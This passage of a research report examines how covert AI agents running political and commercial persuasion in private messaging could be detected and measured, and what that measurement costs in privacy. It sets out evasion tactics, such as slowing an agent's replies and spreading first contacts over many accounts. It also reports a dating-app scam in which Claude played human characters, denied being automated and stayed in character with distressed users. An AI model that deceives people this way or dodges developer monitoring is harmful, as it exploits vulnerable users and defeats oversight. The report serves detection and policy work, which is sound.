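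The Partnership for Information and Democracy warns that covert operators register as small businesses, news outlets or civic initiatives to get the privileges of a business account. A verified business can therefore be a real organization with a misleading purpose.

### Registering to text Americans

American phone carriers identify bulk senders before the first text goes out. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sets stricter rules for texts sent by organizations than for texts between ordinary people. Some political texting companies used to treat their messages as texts between ordinary people, but Twilio's *CTIA's Updated 2019 Messaging Principles and Best Practices* explains that the 2019 guidelines clearly classify these messages as texts from organizations. Ricci (2026) argues in *Beyond TCPA Compliance* that, for a company planning a text campaign, passing the industry's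 registration and vetting matters as much in practice as complying with the law.

A company called The Campaign Registry manages 10DLC for the major carriers. 10DLC is the registration scheme for bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. According to SignalWire's *Campaign Registry*, the company checks an organization's legal name, address and tax number against several databases. If they don't match, the organization can't register a texting campaign until it corrects the details or wins an appeal. "Campaign" here means any program of messages, including a pharmacy's reminders.

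Political committees also need a token from Campaign Verify, a nonprofit that confirms who they are. Carriers have required this for ten-digit numbers since 2021. In February 2026 they extended it to toll-free numbers and short codes, the five- or six-digit numbers that large senders use (Bandwidth, *Campaign Verify tokens required for Toll-Free and Short Code, February 2026*). Approval usually takes a few minutes to two business days. The token also removes T-Mobile's cap on how much a political sender can text, which gives committees a practical reason to get one (Bandwidth, *Campaign Verify tokens for political messaging*).

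If a campaign registers, the registration largely establishes which organization is behind a number. Carriers can also count how many people the campaign texted and how many wrote back, and they could in principle read the agent's messages. But none of the identity checks that SignalWire lists would show whether a person or an AI writes the replies.

The political label also leaves out some political senders. Prompt's *What is Campaign Verify?* says the service accepts candidates, parties and committees registered with an election authority, but not businesses, charities or the advocacy groups that American tax law calls 501(c)(4) organizations. A count of verified committees would therefore miss any political texts that these excluded organizations send.

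Registration also does not guarantee that recipients agreed to hear from the sender. Bandwidth notes that under the industry's rules, taking phone numbers from a voter registration list does not count as consent. A voter who gets an unwanted text can opt out or complain, and carriers can use those responses much as WhatsApp uses blocks. A polite agent that answers questions may annoy fewer people than a mass mailing, and so produce fewer complaints per person contacted.

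### An agent that gets replies

WhatsApp's 2019 account predates AI agents that can hold a persuasive conversation, and it gives no results for them. But its signals suggest which campaigns would stand out. Most people ignore a stranger, so the number of conversations a campaign wants determines how many first messages it has to send:

first contacts = conversations ÷ share who reply

A campaign needs about 1.15 million first contacts to get 21,000 conversations at Wisconsin's higher reply rate, 210,000 if one person in ten replies, and 42,000 if half do. Contacting 1.15 million people would look like bulk messaging, however well the agent talks afterwards. Contacting 42,000 would be much less conspicuous, particularly if the operator spread the messages over many accounts. About 90% of WhatsApp messages in 2019 went from one person to another, so a private chat is not unusual in itself.

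Several signals remain even when most people reply, but legitimate senders share all of them.

| Signal | Who else shows it | What might tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Many first contacts from a new account | Campaign volunteers, delivery drivers, someone with a new number | Whether recipients have the sender's number or expected a message |
| Many long conversations at once | Customer service desks | Customers usually write first |
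| Long replies within a second | Shops' automated assistants, staff who paste in prepared answers | Whether the account presents itself as a business |
| Many accounts on one device or network | Families, offices, internet cafés | Whether the accounts registered together and behave alike |

Of these senders, volunteers would be the hardest to distinguish from an AI agent, because both contact strangers for a few weeks before an election, often from new numbers, and try to keep the conversation going. Metadata might show that an account is campaigning, but it is poor evidence of whether a person or an AI is writing the messages.

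Holding many conversations at once is a better clue that an account is run by an AI agent. The debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took about 95 seconds per reply, or 38 replies an hour with no breaks. If an agent kept that pace in 100 conversations at once, and the people it talked to took as long to answer, it would send about 1,900 replies an hour, roughly 50 times as many as one debater could. But a team of 50 people sharing an account, as a customer service desk might, would look the same.

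False alarms are a serious problem for a service as large as WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users. A detector that wrongly flagged only one ordinary account in 10,000 would flag about 200,000 of them. A covert campaign with 500 accounts would then make up about one flag in 400, even if the detector caught all of them. Looking for groups of accounts that share a device, a network and a registration date would help, since ordinary accounts rarely share all three.

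A service can also use metadata to decide whom to ask for more evidence. Messenger can prompt a user to share recent messages with an AI for analysis when their dealings with a new contact fit a pattern common in scams, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026). The same approach could work for political persuasion, although users who regard the contact as a friend may decline to share their messages.

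### What it costs an agent to slow down

An operator worried about detection could make the agent write at a human length and speed. This would remove the most obvious timing signals but make the agent less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI in this way, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), or about 30%.

Slowing down makes each conversation harder to distinguish from a human one, but the campaign would then need roughly 1.4 times as many conversations to have the same total effect. If the reply rate stayed the same, it would also need 1.4 times as many first contacts, which are among the easiest things for a service to count.

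Slowing the AI did not make people leave sooner. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted one and 4.7 for the coached debaters. The participants were paid, though, and a voter might not wait a minute and a half for each answer. The software can write to other people during the wait, so a slower pace doesn't force the operator to hold fewer conversations.

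Slowing down may reduce an agent's persuasiveness less in text messages, because an agent that already writes short texts may have already lost part of the 4.2 points. The experiment didn't measure detection, so it can't show how much harder the slower agent would be to find.

### Counting reach after a tip

Metadata is more useful for counting the people a known campaign reached than for finding an unknown campaign. Suppose a tipline passes a suspicious number to WhatsApp, and the company links it to 300 other accounts through their devices and registration dates. Without reading any messages, WhatsApp could then count the people those accounts contacted, how many of them replied, and how many were still replying a month later. A tipline can't provide these figures, and a panel can only estimate them.

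The accuracy of the company's count of people contacted would depend on how well it linked the campaign's accounts. If it missed half of the accounts, it could miss about half of the people contacted, and if it included accounts from an unrelated office on the same network, the total would be too high. It would also need to count each person only once, because several of the campaign's accounts might contact the same voter.

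### Proving what a message contained

Metadata can't show what an agent argued, but a recipient can reveal it by reporting the conversation. Anyone can fake a screenshot, so the service needs a way to verify the report. *Message franking*, which Facebook introduced in Messenger's encrypted chats in 2016, lets the service check that a reported message is genuine without being able to read any others.

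It relies on a function, H, that turns a key and some data into a short tag. Anyone who has both can compute the tag again, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the data, or find a different key and data that give the same tag. When someone sends a message m, their app picks a random key k and computes

c = H(k, m)

The app encrypts m and k together so that only the recipient can read them, and attaches c, which reveals nothing about the message. The service can't read the message but adds a stamp, using a secret key s that only it has:

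t = H(s, c, sender, recipient, time)

The recipient's app decrypts the message, checks that m and k produce c, and rejects the message if they don't. If the recipient reports the message, their app sends m, k, c and t to the service, while all other messages stay encrypted. The service then computes both tags again. If the first matches, m is the message that c stood for. If the second matches, c passed through the service from that sender to that recipient at that time. The recipient therefore can't alter or invent a message, and the sender can't deny that their account sent the reported message.

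This would deal with much of the fabrication that threatens tiplines. It would not stop a rival from setting up two accounts and having one send incriminating messages to the other, because those messages would actually have been sent. It also would not show who controls an account or whether an AI wrote the messages. The recipient chooses which messages to report, and could leave out the one in which the agent said who it worked for. The service may be able to see from its metadata that other messages existed and ask for them.

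Only the service can check the stamp, because only it has the key s. A fact-checker who received a franked conversation would need the company's help to verify it. The service could instead use a public digital signature that anyone can check, but then anyone who leaked a private message could also prove who had sent it. Either way, message franking depends on a recipient who is suspicious enough to report the message.

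### Bans without error rates

WhatsApp publishes how many accounts it bans, but not how many of those bans are mistakes or how many abusive accounts it misses, so the ban counts are hard to interpret. It banned 9.8 million accounts in India in June 2025, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp suspends over 9.8 million accounts in India in June*, and about 5.5 million in April 2026. Abuse may have fallen, the software may have banned fewer accounts by mistake, or it may have missed more abusive ones.

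It is also hard to learn much about campaigns from the number of accounts a service bans. WhatsApp took down 6.8 million accounts "linked to criminal scam centers" in the first half of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). If WhatsApp was banning even 20 million accounts a month at the time, the scam-center accounts were under 6% of its bans. A service can remove some of a campaign's accounts as ordinary spam without noticing that they are connected, much as Reddit removed about 20 of the AI accounts on r/changemyview.

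The closest thing to an error rate for WhatsApp's bans comes from India, where the law requires monthly reports on complaints. In June 2025 WhatsApp received 16,069 appeals against bans through its complaints process and acted on 756 accounts as a result, or 4.7% of appeals. This doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because WhatsApp decides the appeals itself and received only about one for every 600 bans. Someone who loses an account may find it easier to open another than to complain.

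On 3 August 2026 a number of WhatsApp users found their accounts under review and all features blocked for 24 hours. A spokesperson said, "Sometimes we get this wrong", in Outlook Business' *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts put under review* (2026). Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) reports that the notice on users' screens mentioned their account activity and device information, but the company did not say what had triggered the reviews.

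Services have little reason to publish more. A large number of bans makes a company look vigilant, but users would see from an error rate how often it bans innocent people, and governments would ask questions about an estimate of missed campaigns. WhatsApp says that too much openness would weaken its defences, which is a fair reason to keep the exact signals secret but a weaker reason to withhold an error rate. The company could have reviewers check a random sample of banned accounts and publish the share banned by mistake. Spammers would learn almost nothing from that figure about how to avoid a ban.

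The Partnership for Information and Democracy recommends that platforms share information about their moderation decisions with independent researchers, while protecting users' privacy. Without this information, outsiders can't repeat the review, because they have neither the metadata nor a list of the banned accounts.

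## What AI developers can see in their own records

The developer of a hosted model, which customers use over the internet on the developer's machines, receives the text of every conversation an agent holds through it, often without knowing who the other person is. A company that runs an encrypted messaging app can see who contacted whom but not what they wrote. Outside the campaign and its vendors, the model's developer may be the only party with all the tailored messages in one place.

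A campaign's instructions to the model make it much easier to link conversations that share no wording. Campaign software typically sends the model these instructions and the conversation so far with each request. If an agent held 21,316 conversations, the higher count from Wisconsin, and wrote five replies in each, the developer would receive the same instructions more than 100,000 times. A search for those instructions would find all the conversations even if every reply was different. The instructions can also show a campaign's purpose, for example if they direct a shopping assistant to favour one brand.

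### How developers search their records

Users send too many messages for employees to read, so developers start with classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of a forbidden use. A classifier can block a reply or flag an account for an investigator. The investigator then examines what else the account did and looks for other accounts that share its instructions or network connections.

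Each message in a campaign may look harmless, so it also helps to search for patterns across conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built for this. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups the answers by meaning, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. The tool then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see the remaining summaries and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

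In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, the tool identified the right broad category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so summarizing all 21,316 from Wisconsin would have cost around $10.

For safety investigations, Anthropic turned off the size limits and the final privacy check, and let a few authorized staff trace groups back to accounts. With the size limits on, the tool would discard a campaign that ran from a single account. One search found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Another found many accounts requesting search keywords on one topic, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a search for matching text would have missed several of the attempts they found.

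The tool also revealed classifier errors. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and had also wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Poor detection of role-play matters for measuring persuasion campaigns because an agent that poses as a friend is also playing a role.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used the tool on conversations about American politics. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material. Tamkin and colleagues caution that the tool can miss rare behaviour and can't prove that something isn't happening.

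Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and tested it with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received summaries based on about 250,000 conversations.

These studies would probably have missed an automated persuasion campaign. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they excluded business customers and anyone who connects their own software to Claude, which is how someone would normally run a texting agent. The studies also kept the minimum group sizes, which Anthropic plans to raise substantially because outside privacy testers linked one group to a popular open-source project. Such limits don't guarantee privacy.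 In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got around them on a local copy of the tool by planting their own conversations.

The wording of a question can also create false findings. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. A researcher who asked a model what each conversation was meant to persuade someone to do would need to allow "nothing" as an answer.

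### What the 2026 reports found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations. Most used Claude to plan campaigns or write material for websites, broadcasters and social media.

Anthropic linked a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia to a technology company in Istanbul. The operator used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a false news site called Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic found the operator's account through its own detection systems, then used what it recovered to map the rest of the operation. An outsider might have spotted the fake accounts, but would have had much more trouble discovering the plan for each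 constituency.

Another operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 false news sites. Anthropic traced it to a French advertising agency that appeared to change its politics to suit its clients. The agency had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, but in every request it asked for the same output structure, exact character limits, and three or four links to other articles on the site.

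Anthropic says it identified the agency's account during ongoing investigations into influence operations. It had detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Investigators connected the sites to one operator through their shared hosting setup. Both clues came from the sites, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic could have found the operation from its own records alone. A campaign by text message might leave neither clue.

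| Operation | What stayed the same across requests | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 false news sites | Output structure, article length, number of links | Ongoing investigations |
| False news for rural Bangladesh | Batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions | Internal investigation |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Batches of exactly 50 posts | Tip from OpenAI |
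| Iranian opposition network | Shared memory files with banned words and approved sources | Internal investigation |

Anthropic found seven of the nine cases through its own detection or investigations. The other two began with tips. OpenAI sent the one about the Kenyan case, and researchers who study the Wagner Group sent the one about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Both produced short posts for public social media, so neither is an example of persuasion in private conversations.

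Users in the report's first group asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that explained how they built believable accounts and avoided detection. This gave OpenAI evidence of their methods that it could not have obtained from the posts. But an operator who kept such documents away from ChatGPT would have been harder to identify, so the published cases may overrepresent careless operators.

### AI agents in private chats

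The closest documented example of AI agents trying to influence many people in private is a scam in which, Anthropic found, a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people and handled about 2.36 million messages. The apps targeted Americans and were advertised as fully human.

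About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI characters. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. Claude's instructions were never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for calls or photos, and to take each person through a fixed series of conversational stages. Messages used up a quota that users paid to refill. The software also tracked which users were becoming suspicious.

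The apps reached about as many people in two weeks as the Wisconsin agent conversed with in nearly three weeks, and their conversations were much longer. If they reached close to 25,000 people, the average was about 94 messages per person. This suggests that agents can keep people talking well beyond the ten turns allowed in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. However, a small number of very long conversations could have raised the average, and people on a dating app are looking for someone to talk to.

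The case also shows why checking conversations one by one isn't enough. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, where staying in character is normal and users know they are talking to an AI. The studio deceived users in how it advertised the apps, and no conversation revealed this. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

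Anthropic does not estimate how much the characters increased spending. Long conversations used up more of the quota, so message counts offer a weak clue, but some people would also have paid to keep chatting with a real match. To measure the increase, a researcher would need to compare spending by similar users randomly assigned to AI characters or real people.

A political case in the same report involved fewer private conversations but a more elaborate deception. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then imitate him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize that AI was involved. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of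 people in Iran. The contacts' trust in the activist may have made the messages more persuasive than a stranger's, but the report doesn't measure this.

In another case, an operator whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. The operator didn't speak Arabic. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated replies as they arrived and gave advice during the conversations. Claude assisted a human recruiter instead of running the conversations by itself, so the operator's time still limited how many there could be.

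### How the reports measure impact

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*. The scale ranks an operation by how far its content visibly spreads.

| Category | What an operation has to do | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Spread in one community on one platform | Kenyan posts; tariff and technology posts in OpenAI's June report |
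| Two | Reach several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Malaysian platform; 70 false news sites; Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Reach several communities on several platforms | False news for rural Bangladesh |
| Four | Get mainstream media to amplify it | Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station |
| Five | Get celebrities, candidates or other prominent people to amplify it | – |
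| Six | Trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or call for violence | – |

*Ratings by Anthropic and OpenAI.*

Nimmo wanted researchers to be able to compare operations quickly using evidence others could check. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale avoids measuring changes in people's behaviour. This makes sense for public propaganda, where a story that never leaves a few fake accounts can't have influenced many people.

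The scale works poorly for private conversations. Suppose a covert campaign texted with 21,000 voters and persuaded 5% of them, or about 1,050. It would probably be in Category One or Two, because it stayed on one channel and nobody else spread its messages. The Kenyan operation, which Anthropic says failed to reach any real people, is in Category One. In principle, a private campaign that led to concrete action could be in Category Six, but somebody would first have to discover the campaign and connect the action to it.

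The Iranian opposition network shows the same problem. Anthropic put the network in Category Two because it distributed material through its own media outlets and supporting accounts. The conversations with the activist's contacts didn't affect the rating, although they may have been the most persuasive part of the operation.

Low ratings can also reflect early intervention. Anthropic can sometimes see an operation while its operators are still building it, and in several cases it banned the accounts before they attracted an audience. In these cases, the rating reflects how far the operation got, not how much influence it would have had without the ban.

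*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that would also cover conversations between individuals and AI. It quotes Anthropic's April 2025 statement that operations based on building relationships needed new measures alongside the Breakout Scale. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what it would probably have been without the operation. Neither company's ratings meet that standard.

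Developers could still describe private campaigns better than a Breakout category does by publishing how many people an agent talked to, how long the conversations lasted and how often people said they had changed their minds. They could count people only if the operator's software distinguished one recipient from another in its requests. None of these figures would measure persuasive effect, since some people agree just to be polite or to end the conversation.

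### What developers can't see

A developer has no record of a campaign whose operators run an open-weight model on their own machines, and persuasion training can make even a small open-weight model effective. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes running Chinese open-weight models locally, but the operators in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't determine why.

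An operator can also use a hosted model to build a system and an open-weight model to run it. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. The same approach would work for a persuasion campaign. Investigators would then need evidence from outside the developer's records, such as the leaked GoLaxy documents that Lawfare describes. GoLaxy is a company with ties to Chinese intelligence, and its system builds psychological profiles and generates online personas.

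Other campaigns use models from several developers. The dating apps used Claude for the AI characters, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies to the paid workers, and a third model to edit profile pictures. Each developer could see only its own part until Anthropic shared its findings. A campaign could also split its conversations between two companies, and each would underestimate the campaign's reach.

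Accounts are an unreliable guide to who is responsible. The operator in Bangladesh rotated among 29 accounts, while another account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A legitimate texting company that served a hundred campaigns might have just one account with the developer. Grouping conversations by their instructions would help in all these cases, unless the operator varied the instructions too. Some customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations, so there is nothing to search later.

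AI developers can see more of a campaign's delivery when the model holds conversations than when it writes posts. Anthropic says that when its model writes posts, the company's visibility ends once the operation is live. When a model holds conversations, each new reply passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can watch the campaign as it happens. However, the developer can't see people who never reply to a standard opening text. If the Wisconsin agent had used a hosted model, the developer could have counted 21,316 conversations, but not the roughly 1.15 million people who received a text and didn't start one. The developer also couldn't have seen whether anyone voted differently.

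AI-written text can also be a small part of a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with social media posts written by ChatGPT and led to a supposed research institute. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website. Of the 36 articles investigators checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Investigators found the first lead in OpenAI's records, but most of the evidence about the institute came from the public internet.

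### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic says its September report contains the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The report can therefore show that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is. The nine influence operations in the report could be most of what Anthropic found or a small fraction of it, and the number also depends on how many investigators Anthropic assigned to the work.

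AI companies also have an interest in what they disclose. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it. OpenAI's June report concerned criticism of data centers, which its business depends on, and accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. That interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that neither operation seemed to have gained much genuine engagement. But the ChatGPT records behind its conclusions are much harder for outsiders to check than the posts it attributes to the operations.

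Developers could make the selection less of a problem by publishing some routine figures. A developer could report how many suspected persuasion campaigns it investigated, how many it confirmed, and how many of the investigations began with outside tips. It could also plant test campaigns in its own traffic and publish the share its investigators found. None of this would require releasing anyone's conversations or telling campaign operators which signals gave them away.

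## What measurement costs in privacy

People who forward a chat to a tipline, donate their message history or join a sentinel panel agree to share their own messages, but the person at the other end usually doesn't know that researchers have the conversation. Garimella and Chauchard note that a WhatsApp donor can't consent for anyone else in a chat. Researchers therefore have to get permission from everybody, which is often impractical, or make the others impossible to identify. Asking permission works especially badly for studying covert AI campaigns, because the request would warn the operator that researchers had found the agent.

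### The people who didn't agree

A few donors can expose many other people. In Uttar Pradesh, 3,500 people donated data from WhatsApp groups that had at least 300,000 memberships in total, or nearly 90 per donor, although some people belonged to several groups and many probably never posted.

One-to-one chats each expose fewer people than group chats but are often more intimate. Indian donors in an earlier pilot had an average of 140 one-to-one chats each. At that rate, a panel of 3,000 people would give researchers 420,000 chats. If 12 of these were with a covert agent, researchers would hold about 35,000 unrelated chats for each one they wanted.

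Even people who take no part in a conversation can lose privacy. A voter might tell an agent that her brother has lost his job and can't afford his insulin. She can agree to share her messages with researchers, but her brother never agreed to let them know about his health.

### Whether an AI agent has a privacy claim

An AI agent has no obvious privacy claim of its own. EU data-protection law covers natural persons (human beings), and US rules for federally funded research define a human subject as a living individual. The organization behind the agent may want to keep its methods secret, but it chose to send its messages to strangers, who are generally free to show them to others.

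This answer helps less than it seems to, because researchers usually have to read a conversation before they can tell that one side is an agent, and until then they have to assume it may be a person. Campaign conversations are rare, so even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many ordinary conversations for each campaign conversation it caught. If researchers treated every flagged sender as a machine with no right to privacy, most of the messages they read would be from people.

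Some campaigns also mix people and AI. On the dating apps that Anthropic investigated, about a quarter of the profiles users saw belonged to real people. Campaign staff can take over a conversation from an agent, too. The problem is much smaller when an agent introduces itself as an AI, as the one in Wisconsin did, but those campaigns need the least investigation.

Researchers could look for evidence outside a conversation before reading it. For example, each panelist's phone could send researchers only a coded version of every unknown sender's number. They would ask to see messages only when the same code appeared on several phones and didn't belong to a pharmacy or a delivery company. This would leave most private chats unread, but it would miss some campaigns that use many numbers. If 12 panelists talked to an agent that used 100 numbers, there would be about a 50% chance that at least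 two of them were contacted from the same number. With 1,000 numbers, the chance would be about 6%.

### How existing projects protect the other side

WhatsApp Explorer, the tool Garimella and Chauchard built, excludes one-to-one chats, and their published protocol also excludes groups with fewer than four members. Software replaces names and contact details with codes, and the researchers then delete the key that could reverse them. Staff who check the text by hand also remove place names, identification numbers and other personal details. Software blurs faces in most pictures, and staff later blur street signs, tattoos and distinctive clothes.

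These protections are strong, but the messages leave the donor's phone before the software removes the names, so donors have to trust the researchers' system. They also have to trust the staff who check the text, since they can recognize a neighbour's story even without a name.

The iPhone app built by Schaffner and colleagues avoids much of this by extracting links, dates and message counts on the donor's phone. It replaces each name with a label such as "User1", and donors can delete individual links before sending anything. This still doesn't make everyone anonymous. In a chat between two people, a researcher who knows the donor may easily guess who "User1" is, and a link to a family photo album could confirm the guess.

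Researchers who join public WhatsApp groups sometimes announce themselves and let members opt out. Schaffner and colleagues ask how long a researcher should wait for objections, and what happens to members who don't see the announcement. They also warn that people may talk less freely once they know a researcher is there.

All these protections make covert agents harder to find. Leaving out small chats excludes the chats where an agent is most likely to be, and collecting only links misses any agent that never sends one. Removing names on the phone keeps more of the useful text, but software can miss a nickname or a description of someone's job. For a study of persuasion, the best compromise is probably to process everything on the phone, send only coded sender numbers at first, and ask the panelist before collecting any text.

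### Who sees what

| Instrument | Who sees the content | Uninvolved people affected | What a leak or government demand could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipline | Tipline staff | Few, mainly the other person in each reported chat | Who reported whom, and the messages |
| Data donation | Researchers, usually after software removes names | Everyone in the donated chats | Months or years of private messages |
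| Sentinel panel | Software, and researchers if it flags something | Everyone who writes to a panelist | Stored messages, and new ones as they arrive |
| Decoy account | Researchers | Few, such as people who dial a wrong number | The decoys and whoever contacted them |
| Service metadata | Nobody | Everyone who uses the service | Who contacted whom, and when |
| AI developer's records | Software and authorized staff | Everyone whose messages reach the model | Conversations, often without names |
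| Scanning on users' devices | Software, and reviewers if it flags something | Everyone who uses the app | Flagged messages, including false alarms |

Tiplines intrude least, because a person chooses one suspicious conversation and sends it, but they can't show how many people a campaign reached. Researchers can measure that with panels, but only by collecting messages from many uninvolved people.

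Panels and donation projects also create a readable copy of messages that encryption had kept from everyone but the participants. WhatsApp can't give a government the content of an encrypted chat because it doesn't have it, but a university with 3,000 people's messages on a server could, and seizing that server would be easier than seizing thousands of phones. *Policy Directions on Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments already try to get encrypted messages from the people in the conversation. In Cameroon, state agents have seized phones from suspected dissenters to inspect their data, and critics accuse local police in India of coercing people into revealing their WhatsApp chats.

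Researchers may also find evidence of a crime that the law requires them to report. Garimella and Chauchard planned to consult an ethics board with specialists from India and Brazil within three days of finding any. They chose not to set a fixed rule, because courts in both countries might be politically biased. Collecting and keeping less data is a more dependable protection. If a panel deletes unflagged messages after a week, a thief or a prosecutor can get at most a week of them.

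### What metadata reveals

Alphonso and colleagues recommend that governments and platforms explore metadata analysis and better user reporting instead of measures that undermine encryption. Metadata analysis doesn't require anyone to read messages, but it can still be very revealing. If somebody calls a cancer clinic, then her sister, then a hospice, an observer can guess why without hearing the calls. A list of everyone who messaged a particular journalist in the week before a leak could identify the source.

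Metadata is also easier to search than conversations, since one query can find all of a person's contacts. The Partnership for Information and Democracy quotes Data Privacy Brazil, which argues that the time, date and participants of a conversation are as revealing as its content. Brazil's draft Bill 2630/2020 would have made services retain metadata, but its sponsors withdrew it after civil society groups campaigned against it. The Partnership adds that large stores of data become more dangerous if a later government stops respecting the rule of law.

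Some governments want to trace individual messages. India requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or authorized official orders it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The orders are limited to serious offences and don't require the service to disclose the message's contents. A measurement program that made services keep more metadata would increase the data available for tracing senders under such orders.

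How much privacy users lose depends on whether a service uses records it already has or starts to keep new ones. If a tipline reports a suspicious number and WhatsApp counts the people that number contacted, the company learns little new about them. Keeping every user's contact records for years in case a campaign turns up would be much harder to justify.

### Scanning messages on users' devices

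Client-side scanning lets a service examine encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. It checks them on the phone, before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The simplest kind compares pictures with fingerprints of known illegal images and reports any match. Other kinds use AI to look for new illegal images or suspicious text.

In the European dispute over scanning for child sexual abuse, supporters argue that detection finds victims and offenders whom nobody would otherwise report. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the European Commission says that reports of newly created abuse material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, and reports of grooming twelvefold. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), which ten companies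 and industry groups signed, warned that reports would probably fall if services lost their legal basis for scanning, as they did during a lapse in 2021. The statement defends voluntary detection in general and doesn't discuss scanning on devices. The foundation has also argued that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy, because the software only has to recognize images already on a list.

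Opponents reply that encryption is pointless if software scans messages before the app encrypts them. More than 500 scientists made this argument in an open letter in September 2025. In passages Breyer quotes in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, they also warned that current detectors make too many errors for use on hundreds of millions of people and that abusers can evade them. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 signed another letter before a meeting of EU ambassadors on 2 December. Breyer campaigns against the proposal, but the objection about errors doesn't depend on his politics. It is strongest for new images and text, which software has to classify because it can't match them to known material.

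The EU's current exception for child protection lets services voluntarily scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse, but it doesn't cover encrypted chats. The previous exception expired on 3 April 2026, and the current one, adopted in July, runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt apps. The text in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to cover a message that is still on the sender's phone and not yet encrypted.

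The permanent rules are still under negotiation. In the Internet Society's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position*, a coalition that defends encryption says both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, entered the talks opposed to making encrypted services scan users' devices. The remaining dispute is mainly about voluntary scanning. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament wants any monitoring to target particular users with a judge's permission, while the Council and Commission disagree.

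By late November the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out, but a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, has put that in doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the proposal would drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that the change could permit scanning on devices. The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December 2026 but had not announced a deal as of 5 December.

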